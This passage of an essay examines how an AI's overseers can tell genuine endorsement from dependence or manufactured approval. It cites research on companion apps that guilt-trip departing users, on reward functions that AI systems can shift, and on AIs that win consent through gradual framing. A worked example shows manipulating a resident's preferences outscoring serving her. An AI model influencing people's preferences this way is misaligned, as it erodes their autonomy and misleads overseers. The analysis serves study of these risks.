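Whether an alternative is acceptable, however, does not depend on the person's tastes. Someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink is not forced to drink champagne. Colburn suggests that an option is unacceptable only if it would bring serious harm that nobody could reasonably expect a person to bear, including harm to people whose well-being she treats as her own. Leaving would meet that standard for a daughter whose mother would miss her care visits, but not for a user who would have to learn a new set of menus.

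Bornschein also shows how disregarding forced choices can hurt the people who make them. If courts refused to enforce any agreement that a very poor person made for lack of an acceptable alternative, poor people would find it harder to borrow or trade their way out of poverty. Bornschein is criticizing a theory of free markets, but an AI's overseers could cause similar harm. If a council ignored people's requests because they depended on the AI, those people would have less say over it than people who hardly use it.

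### A test for a real exit

An exit option is a real chance to leave an arrangement at a cost the person can bear. An overseer can check for one by asking about five things:

1. A known alternative: does the person know of another way to get what the AI provides, and does she have an accurate idea of what it is like?
2. A bearable cost: could she leave without serious harm, counting money, time and distress?
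3. No penalty: would she lose only the AI's service, or also something she is owed anyway?
4. Portable data and relationships: could she take her records, settings and contacts with her and, if she has a companion, its character and its memory of her?
5. Enough time away to judge: could she stop for long enough to find out what life is like without the AI, and come back if she preferred it?

Losing a better service by leaving is different from suffering a penalty for leaving. If the AI repairs boilers faster than a council officer can, anyone who leaves will wait longer for repairs because they have given up the faster service. If we treated every such loss as a sign of pressure, an AI would seem more coercive the more useful it became. Losing a place in the care queue, however, is a penalty if the council owes residents care visits whether or not they leave.

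Leaving is bearable if people still have enough afterward, even if they have less. In *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that an unconditional basic income is the most effective way to guarantee everyone an acceptable exit option in a modern economy. The council could apply this idea by giving residents who opt out the money for their care visits to spend elsewhere, much as the 1976 commission wanted prisoners to have other work at comparable pay.

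Staying is stronger evidence of endorsement when residents have a better way to leave. Suppose that, after the council improves the exit, 95% of residents who endorse the AI's control stay for a year, but only 40% of the others do. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a resident endorsed the AI's control, a year of use would raise that to about 70%. This is still well short of certainty because some people would stay out of habit, as people do when they keep paying for gym memberships they don't use. The council could reduce this problem by having residents choose between the AI and a council officer once a year, on a form with neither box ticked in advance.

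Each resident may be able to leave even if they can't all leave. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* discusses a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which each of ten prisoners is free to leave, but as soon as one does, the other nine are locked in. Similarly, if the district's officer can handle only 50 cases, any one resident can switch from the AI to the officer, but the whole district can't. Some residents may also stay with the AI so that someone who needs the officer more can have the place. A low number of departures therefore doesn't show that residents want an AI to run the whole district, and the council would have to ask them that separately.

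People may also be unable to judge an arrangement until they have spent time outside it. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users reported somewhat greater well-being than people who kept their accounts, and after the experiment they used Facebook less and valued it less. They had apparently overvalued it at first, partly because they did not know what a month without it would be like.

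A break from an AI could just as well make people value it more. Either way, a resident who spends a month with the council officer and then goes back to the AI gives better evidence of endorsement than one who has never been away. (Miss Allcard's silence counted against her for a related reason, since she kept it up for years after leaving the sisterhood.)

### "Freely given" consent in European data law

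European law already applies a test like this to consent to the use of personal data, which must be "freely given" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 42 UK GDPR*, consent is not free if someone has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* adds that consent should not count if there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the other party is a public authority. Under the same recital, consent is presumed not to be free if a service depends on it without needing the data.

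People with much less power than the other side can still consent freely if they lose nothing by refusing. The European Data Protection Board gives examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse when their employer asks to monitor them with cameras. But an employer can ask for consent to film part of an office if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Similarly, a town can ask residents for their email addresses to send them news about roadworks, because those who decline lose no core service and can read the same news on its website.

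The district's opt-out would clearly fail this test, because residents who use it lose their place in the care queue. The AI might still be allowed to process their data, since consent is only one of six legal grounds for doing so and, according to the guidelines, others are usually more suitable for public authorities. The council could likewise stop claiming that residents chose the AI's control in general, and instead defend the system as fair, effective and accountable to elected councillors.

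The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) is about whether a large online platform can make people choose between accepting tracking for personalised advertising and paying a fee. The EDPB concluded that in most cases a platform can't obtain valid consent if it offers only these two options, and that it should consider adding a free version with less intrusive advertising. People who refuse both may lose touch with friends, miss job openings or have to abandon years of posts and followers. The harm is likely to be greater if the platform was free when they joined and introduced the choice later. The EDPB judges whether there is an imbalance of power by looking at the company's market position, how hard it is to switch, how much a person relies on the service and who its main audience is.

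The law has a counterpart to most of the exit test. The EDPB asks about alternatives, costs and penalties, and notes that people keep their right to a portable copy of their data even after they lose access. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) also tell platforms to present different recommendation systems equally and not to nudge people towards the one that profiles them. But the law has no close counterpart to the test's requirement of enough time away.

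The gap between agreeing and wanting can be very large. In *Explaining consented data*, Rijo (2026) contrasts two consent rates: 99.9% on websites that make people choose between tracking and paying, and a "real" rate of between 0.16% and 7%. The lower figures presumably depend on how people are asked. But even if 7% of visitors want tracking and all of them agree to it, 99.9% of the others must be agreeing too, so a click on "accept" is almost no evidence that a visitor wants tracking. Many of these visitors sincerely prefer tracking to paying, but preferring it to the only alternative offered is much less than endorsing it.

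### Companion apps that argue with a goodbye

An app can also make leaving harder at the moment a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They found that about 12% of real conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, contained a farewell. The rate was much higher in long conversations, so the most engaged users were the most likely to tell the app they were leaving.

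The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting one as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The conversations were very short and the user was simulated, so the rates may not hold for people who have talked to the same companion for a year.

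To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built. Each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages after a plain "Goodbye and take care", compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Replies that pleaded, pressed for an answer or pretended to grab the user's arm also kept people longer than the plain goodbye, but by less.

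Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Those who received it enjoyed the prospect of continuing no more than those who received a plain goodbye.

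The participants were strangers paid for a single session, and the manipulative replies delayed them by a minute or two. The experiments don't show that such replies stop anyone from cancelling a subscription. A plain goodbye also gives people little to respond to, so an innocent question might have kept some of them too. But the results give good reason not to treat time spent in an app as approval. Someone who types "I'm leaving" three times looks more engaged in a usage log than someone who leaves at once, and some users stay in order to complain, which Hirschman called voice.

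Complaints and cancellations may not reveal the problem either. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the pretended grab. It was 43 after the "one more thing" reply, not significantly different from the neutral one, although people rated that reply as more manipulative. That reply had also delayed people most, so a company could use it with little fear of losing customers.

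### GPT-4o and Replika

Sometimes a company withdraws an AI and all its users have to leave at once. These forced exits are natural experiments because they include people who would never have tried life without the AI. They show how people react to losing it, not what they would choose.

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models that people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

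ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so the 0.1% would be about 800,000 people, though the number on any one day was probably lower. Most users did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. If one in twenty had access to it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The low share is fairly good evidence that most subscribers were content with newer models or didn't care enough to switch back, but it doesn't show how much those still using GPT-4o stood to lose.

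Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports for Harvard on a study by De Freitas and his colleagues that compared the GPT-5 launch with Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023. Replika made the change after the Italian regulator raised concerns about children. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

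The study measured language and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. The share of negative posts can also rise without more people being unhappy. The increase would have been the same if the same unhappy Replika users had posted about four times as often as before while everyone else posted as usual. For ChatGPT, unhappy users would have had to post about twice as often. This seems unlikely to explain the whole change, but an overseer can't work out from the percentages what share of users were grieving.

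De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and he thinks it can make people more resilient. He worries that it makes users vulnerable to whatever the company does next. That is a reason to care about being able to leave even for people who sincerely endorse their AI companion, since they may have to leave against their will.

### Doubao and Qwen

In China, regulation caused a larger withdrawal. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that rules from the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments took effect on 15 July, banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". On the same day, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended the features that let users create companions with their own personalities and voices. Qwen's shut down immediately. Doubao gave users until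 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted them permanently.

Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, but the last published count of its custom characters, from May 2024, was over 8 million. Some people had made several characters and others had presumably abandoned theirs, so it is unclear how many people lost a companion they cared about.

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked to a character based on the video game *Genshin Impact* for about two years, at one point for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of self-doubt and helped her see her own worth. She understood the regulatory reasons for the closure but thought it was done bluntly, without regard for users' rights and emotional investment.

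A user called Chen modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a rights group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another platform, but none of it felt the same. She said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back.

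The rules treat emotional dependence as a harm, and Chen's case gives that view some support. But a ban also applies to Li, whose account suggests that she got something valuable from her companion. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, would prefer better regulation of platforms to outright bans. She also thinks that companies that close a companion should let people save their memories, move their characters and mourn. Doubao's transfer offer partly met these aims, although users doubted that the characters would be the same, because the two apps' servers aren't connected.

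### What a follow-up could find out

We would expect people to grieve and protest the loss of a companion whether it had been good for them or had made them dependent without doing them much good, since people often miss partners who treated them badly. Willingness to pay doesn't show that the companion was good for them, because smokers pay for cigarettes. Their grief may also fade even if the companion was good for them, just as people recover from the deaths of those they loved.

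An overseer could learn more by contacting the same people six months later. They would have had time away, and the company would have less influence over what they said.

| Six months after losing the companion | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| She doesn't want it back and says it kept her from other things | Her earlier approval probably owed a lot to dependence |
| She is coping well, has other company and still wants it back | She probably valued it for good reasons |
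| She is doing worse and has found no replacement | Unclear, because losing effective support and losing a habit can both do this |
| She talks to another companion for just as long | Unclear, because she has not had a break |

These answers would need careful interpretation, because a woman who knows her companion is never coming back may decide she didn't want it anyway, to feel better about the loss. The interviewer should also contact people who never protested, since a sample of protesters would leave out anyone who was quietly relieved.

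A comparison group would help too. Doubao's users could move their companions and Qwen's could not, so if the groups were otherwise similar, comparing them might show how much a transfer eases the loss. A company that plans to retire a model could get a better comparison by retiring it for a randomly chosen half of its users in March and for the rest in September. If the first group felt worse than the second in April but better by August, that would suggest the model had been holding them back. If they still felt worse in August, they had probably lost something that was helping them, or had not had long enough to recover.

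In September the company could let some of the first group choose freely between the old model and its replacement. Their choices would be better evidence than protests on the day of the closure, though still not conclusive. Chen would presumably go straight back, so the company would also have to ask people like her why they made their choice.

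## Approval produced by the power it approves

People can be free to leave an arrangement, have nothing to fear and praise it sincerely, yet may have come to like it through its influence on them. This is roughly true of two of the four residents in the district, the man who stopped wanting a care visit later than six o'clock and the woman the AI persuaded with its monthly messages.

### The fox and the grapes

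In the fable, a fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise theories that judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's existing wants. On such a theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him. This is an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the available options.

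Elster separated this from two other ways wants change. One is deliberate, as when a runner with a ruined knee cultivates an interest in swimming, whereas the fox doesn't notice his wants changing. The other is learning from experience, as when someone who has lived in both the country and the city comes to prefer the city. A learned preference should survive a move back to the country. If she always prefers the place where she currently lives, she didn't learn her preference by comparing the two.

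The council could try this with the six o'clock man by giving him a nine o'clock visit for two months. If he still prefers six after trying both, his preference is probably genuine in the sense the council cares about. If he is equally pleased with whichever time he has, his satisfaction is weak evidence of which one suits him better. The test is much harder to run on a whole way of life, because a two-month trial can't show a resident what it would be like to have grown old under a different system.

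Adaptation can also be good. A musician who loses her hearing and comes to love gardening has adapted to fewer options, and it would be perverse to tell her that she doesn't really love it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that they differ from the fox's because the person endorses them on reflection.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against treating deprived people as unable to judge. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she needs more food, but have decided that keeping his goodwill protects her children. A development worker who met her might wrongly conclude that oppression has damaged her capacity to choose. Khader is still suspicious of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably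 change in better ones. She recommends talking with the woman and widening her options rather than deciding for her.

The man with the six o'clock visit may likewise be giving up a later visit to keep a carer he likes, who only works early. If the council assumed that, like the fox, he had only stopped wanting what he couldn't have, it would move his visit and he would lose the carer.

### Christman's historical condition

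Frankfurt's account concerns how a person's desires fit together now, and the philosopher John Christman adds their history. In a 1991 paper he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. In his later version, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire, in the sense of wanting to disown it, after reflecting on how it arose. In both versions, nothing may distort her reflection.

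The two versions can give different answers. A man whose father bullied him into practising the piano may hate how he learned but love playing. He would have resisted being taught that way, but he doesn't want to disown his love of playing. The later version gives the more plausible answer, and it is close to the definition of endorsement used here. Prinz and Rossi, in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, describe a similar test for political beliefs, based on whether people would keep a belief once they realised how they came to hold it.

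The clause about distortion is difficult to apply to an AI that has talked to someone every day for years, since it may have shaped how she reflects as well as what she wants. Actual regrets are easier to find than hypothetical ones. Sharma and colleagues set up the software that classified Claude conversations to look for users who later felt "talked into" a moral position, and to count them only if they themselves connected their regret to the AI. Someone who credits a therapist with changing her mind doesn't count. This guards against blaming the AI for every change of heart, but it can't detect influence so effective that the user never regretted it.

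### Williams's principle, premise by premise

Bernard Williams was interested in what separates political authority from successful domination. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification, and that their acceptance of it "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" it is meant to justify. This is the critical theory principle. The argument for it can be reconstructed as follows:

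1. Whoever claims authority over people, and not merely the strength to make them obey, owes them a justification.
2. Power does not justify itself.
3. People's acceptance supports a justification only if it depends at least partly on whether the justification is any good.
4. If the power alone produced their acceptance, they would have accepted the justification whether or not it was any good.
5. Their acceptance therefore gives the justification no support, and counting it would let the power justify itself.

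The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. An honest ruler might teach people only sound justifications, so that their acceptance would track the truth. But they would need an independent reason to think the ruler honest. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a ban on the circularity of trusting instructors only because they taught you to. Vogel's driver made the same mistake when she checked her fuel gauge against itself.

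Williams saw that the principle is hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced by" power. According to Prinz and Rossi, he also held that almost any belief passes the test if we judge it by the rest of what people currently believe, while a wholly external standard makes the test pointless. He proposed starting from people's own beliefs and imagining them working through a process of criticism.

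### The word "sole"

In a passage from *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that Aytac quotes, Williams says that if someone learns that somebody's power is "the sole reason" she accepts a moral claim, she has "no reason to go on accepting it". Williams's claim would be far too strong without the word "sole", because almost everything people believe reached them partly through parents, teachers and governments. A woman who learned at a state school that slavery is wrong has plenty of other reasons to think so.

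Suppose a resident thinks the allocation is fair only because of the AI's messages. If she can no longer rely on them, she should go back to not knowing whether it is fair, because losing her only reason to accept a claim doesn't give her a reason to reject it.

The council could find out how much work the messages do by withholding them from a random half of the residents. It could also compare areas where repairs have been quick with areas where they have been slow for some accidental reason, such as a contractor's bankruptcy. Suppose approval comes out like this:

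| | Quick repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the messages | 90% | 85% |
| Does not receive them | 60% | 20% |

Without the messages, well-served residents are three times as likely to approve as badly served ones. The messages reduce that ratio to 1.06, so approval hardly depends on the service anymore, as the fourth premise describes.

The figures don't show that the messages are anyone's sole reason for approving. Among residents with quick repairs, the messages raise approval from 60% to 90%, but some of the additional 30% may approve because of the messages and the repairs together. If the messages led nobody to withhold approval, 60 of every 90 residents who approve would have done so without them. Discarding all 90 approvals because the AI had written to those residents would discard these 60 as well as the 30 that depended on the messages.

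### Influence without domination

Williams meant the principle to expose subtle forms of coercion. Aytac objects that power can produce acceptance in people it does not dominate. In his example, a ruler discriminates against outsiders, and this gives the insiders a sense of shared identity with the ruler. They accept the ruler's authority only because of that identity. Their acceptance fails the principle because the ruler's power produced it, even though the ruler used that power against the outsiders.

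Aytac compares them to a citizen who sees the police arrest a violent man and starts going out late at night. She may even become careless about other dangers. The arrest has influenced her, but the police have coerced only the man they arrested.

The insiders may have lost something too, the ability to judge without bias, but Aytac answers that the ruler probably has the same bias. A propagandist knows what he is hiding from his audience, whereas here neither side can see more than the other. Aytac therefore suggests adding the condition that the power must also be exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. His revised principle would still discount acceptance that rests on indoctrination or censorship.

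This matters if the council wants to know whether the AI dominates people. Suppose the AI gives long-standing residents quicker repairs than newcomers, and they come to believe it is on their side. Aytac's argument gives the council good grounds for not calling them victims. But he agrees that their reasoning is faulty. Their approval would still be weak evidence that the allocation is fair, so the council would do better to ask the newcomers.

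### Rossi's filter

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, keeps the idea of filtering beliefs by how they arose but drops the focus on coercion. He points out that a scholar may be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would still be reckless to use her referee report on it. The powerful are similarly unreliable judges of their own position, so a belief they spread in their own favour is suspect even if it is true and nobody used force. This extension matters for AI systems because most of them can't coerce anyone.

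Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene disagree. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished obeying out of fear or self-interest from obeying because one believes an authority is rightful. They argue that such belief gives a government real legitimacy even if the government helped produce it. Greene values the stable order with little brutality that results. Rossi replies that people can't tell whether they live under a real political order or disguised domination if their rulers have distorted their picture of it, as he thinks the official stories about ethnic origins did under apartheid.

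Both positions are useful to an overseer. If residents sincerely accept the AI's control, switching it off overnight would upset them, whatever the source of their acceptance, which is a reason to proceed carefully. But their acceptance isn't evidence that they would keep their view after learning how it arose.

Rossi admits that his filter would call many familiar institutions into question, including states and families, and he leaves open how much distortion is too much. Whoever operates the filter also decides whose judgments count. A company does this when it discards the approval of users it considers brainwashed and keeps the complaints, or when it does the reverse. Rossi answers that the people subject to a power are best placed to judge it, and that the filter should help them see clearly. For the council, this means showing residents how their beliefs were formed and asking them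 again, rather than discarding their forms.

### A school, a doctor and a competent AI

Compulsory schooling is a harder case for the principle than it looks. The state forces children to attend, and its teachers tell them that the state is legitimate, but schools also teach children to read, and some of them go on to read the state's critics. An important test is whether the same lessons would have produced the same loyalty under a much worse government. Where former pupils regularly vote governments out and campaign to change the constitution, schooling is evidently not the only reason they accept what they still do.

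A good doctor also produces her patients' trust, by making them better. Williams's original principle doesn't apply to her, since she coerces nobody. Rossi's extension shouldn't discount this trust either, though it might seem to apply, because making patients better is itself a reason to trust her. If her treatments had failed, most of her patients would have gone elsewhere. The extension should discount trust in a doctor who told patients that their worsening symptoms proved the treatment was working.

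An AI that wins approval by performing well resembles the good doctor as long as people can recognise bad performance. The man with the wheelchair ramp can, because he remembers how long the old office took. His neighbour, who moved to the district last year, knows only what the AI has told her about normal waiting times. If it let the wait for repairs grow to six weeks and then cut it to three, she might be delighted even if the wait was still longer than when she arrived.

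*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that treating a system as legitimate just because it behaves well "mistakes performance for authorization". The essay defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its exercise is rightful. But an AI could meet that definition by persuading people that it was legitimate, so the definition needs to be paired with something like Williams's principle.

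### An AI that changes how people score it

The same problem has a mathematical form. Engineers often model an AI's task as a Markov decision process: the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter it. If the person's view at each moment scores that moment, the total over $H$ steps is

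$$U = r_{\theta_1}(1) + r_{\theta_2}(2) + \dots + r_{\theta_H}(H)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$ and $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ is the score that someone in that state gives the step. In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later exposure at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the AI gets the highest total by always exposing him.

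In a milder case, influence can work better than good service. Suppose each week the AI can either serve a resident by arranging the care times she asks for, or influence her by sending carers at six and telling her how sensible that is. One week of influence makes her content with six o'clock, and she stays content until the AI starts serving her again.

| | Her original view | Her influenced view |
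|---|---|---|
| Score for a week of service | 6 | 4 |
| Score for a week of influence | −10 | 10 |

Serving her for $H$ weeks gives a total score of $6H$. Influencing her gives $-10$ in the first week and 10 in each week after that, for a total of $10H - 20$. The totals are equal at five weeks, and influence gives the higher total after that. Over a year, influence gives 500 and service gives 312. An overseer who saw only the scores would conclude that the AI did badly in the first week and superbly after that.

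That year of influence would score −520 on her original view and 520 on her influenced view. No policy is best on both views, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. We can't tell from the numbers which view to trust, because they would fit equally well if the AI had talked her into physiotherapy that she dreaded and now loves. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

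Making the AI more short-sighted only sometimes helps. In the example, an AI that plans less than five weeks ahead would serve her. But clickbait brings in traffic immediately and loses a website its readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it even when a far-sighted one might not.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose view should score the AI, and found a flaw in every one.

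| Objective | What scores the AI | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each moment | Can reward changing people early to earn higher scores later |
| Final reward | Their view at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Their view at the start | Can lock in old views, or lead people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The views they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on those views, and can still reward bad influence |
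| Constrained real-time reward | Their current view, with a ban on altering how their views develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Their current view, one step at a time | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
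| ParetoUD | Every view they could come to hold | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. In the care example, a single week of influence is enough to raise it, because the resident ends the week content and scores it 10 instead of 6. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

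The flaw in initial reward is less obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original view still determines its reward.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing on every view the person could reach, and if no other permitted policy is better on one view and at least as good on the rest. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes. The rule does better in the care example. If doing nothing scores zero on both views, a year of service passes easily, with 312 on one view and 208 on the other. But so does a year with 33 weeks of service and 19 of influence, which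 scores 8 on her original view and 322 on her influenced one. The rule guarantees that she is no worse off than without the AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI won't influence her views.

People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Carroll and colleagues think AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

### Proposals from 2026

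Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, and they expect it to recommend doing nothing in many real cases. They would instead let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied she would be looking back from her final state of mind.

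The second limit has the same weakness as final reward. The resident who has come to like six o'clock approves of her year when she looks back on it, so the limit allows the influence. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and want people's values to rest on accurate beliefs. In a case like hers, nearly all the protection would have to come from those two requirements.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts more weight on what a person can still do. It draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well someone's life is going by her real opportunities as well as her satisfaction. On this view, satisfying a preference that an AI induced in her differs from serving a commitment she holds on reflection and can revise. She needs meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, and a say in how the system is run.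 An overseer can check most of these without knowing what she privately thinks. The council may not know whether the six o'clock man has adapted, but it can easily find out whether he could have a nine o'clock visit if he asked.

### Consent to a well-presented plan

People who discussed superintelligent AI online raised a harder version of the problem years ago. Suppose an AI must get people's uncoerced consent before carrying out a plan, and may not lie, mislead by omission, threaten anyone or make them addicted. It could still choose its analogies well and introduce the plan gradually, so that no single step seemed strange. People might end up agreeing to something that would have horrified them at the start.

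One participant concluded that designing an AI to ask for consent was a bad idea. That doesn't follow, because an AI that didn't have to ask could carry out the same plan, as well as plans that people would refuse however well it presented them. Another participant made the better point that being horrified by a plan now isn't enough reason to reject it. Many people in 1800 would have been horrified by heart transplants, and a careful explanation would have changed some of their minds for good reasons.

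The argument does show that banning lies and threats is not enough to make consent informative. An overseer could measure how much approval depends on who presents the plan by having an equally capable AI, under the same rules, argue against it to a separate random group. Suppose 90% accept the plan after hearing the case for it. If only 30% of the other group reject it after hearing the case against, the plan has support that doesn't depend on who presented it. If 85% reject it, the AI could probably have obtained consent to either course, and the overseer has learned mainly that the AI is persuasive.

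## Finding disapproval that people are afraid to state

The resident who fears for her mother's care already disapproves of the AI and is hiding it, so hearing a capable critic would make no difference to her. Researchers who survey people in dictatorships have found ways to estimate how many are hiding their disapproval without asking any of them to admit it.

### Kuran's theory of hidden opposition

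Preference falsification is publicly stating a preference that one does not privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he went into exile. According to *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

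In Kuran's model, people weigh the social rewards of taking a side against the discomfort of lying. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, and let $S$ be the share of the public she expects to side with it openly. She joins the opposition in public if

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x)$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with that side's following. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as her statement gets closer to her real view. A woman who detests the government loses much of this satisfaction by praising it, but she will still praise it if hardly anyone else objects. As $S$ rises, people with milder objections start to speak up too.

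Suppose ten residents of one street all dislike the AI's control. Two of them would criticise it openly if one other person already had. The third would need to see two critics, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Nobody will go first, so all ten say they approve when surveyed. Then the AI misses a care visit, and one of the first two is angry enough to complain alone. The other joins her, then the third resident does, and soon all ten have complained. If the third resident had needed three critics instead of two, the complaints would have stopped at two, but the survey results would have been the same.

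In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their opposition misled one another as well as their governments. Governments also kept secret what they did know. The Czechoslovak government told researchers in its bulletin of poll results that the bulletin was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". An AI that keeps a district's survey results secret could leave each unhappy resident thinking she is the only one.

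An overseer can't use the theory to predict whether a calm district is about to erupt, because contented people and frightened people can look equally calm. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's model in computer simulations, treats sudden cascades as possible but rare. People can also pretend to disapprove. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side. If approval of the AI collapsed after a scandal, some of its new critics might be residents who still liked it but no longer dared to say so.

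### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion as a group without any of them stating it individually:

1. Researchers choose three items that people can support or not, such as three politicians.
2. They divide respondents at random into two groups.
3. One group sees the three items. The other sees the same three plus the sensitive one.
4. Everyone reports how many of the items they support, but not which.
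5. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

Because the groups were chosen at random, both should support about the same number of the first three items on average. Any difference between their averages is then the share of people who support the fourth. In a well-known American example, researchers asked how many events on a list would make people angry. Southerners averaged 1.95 on the short list and 2.37 on a list that added a black family moving in next door, which implies that 42% would be angry about the family.

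The method protects people less well if their answer is zero, because a zero on the longer list reveals that they don't support the sensitive item. Someone who notices this may say "one" to be safe, which makes the estimate of support too high.

### Vladimir Putin's approval ratings

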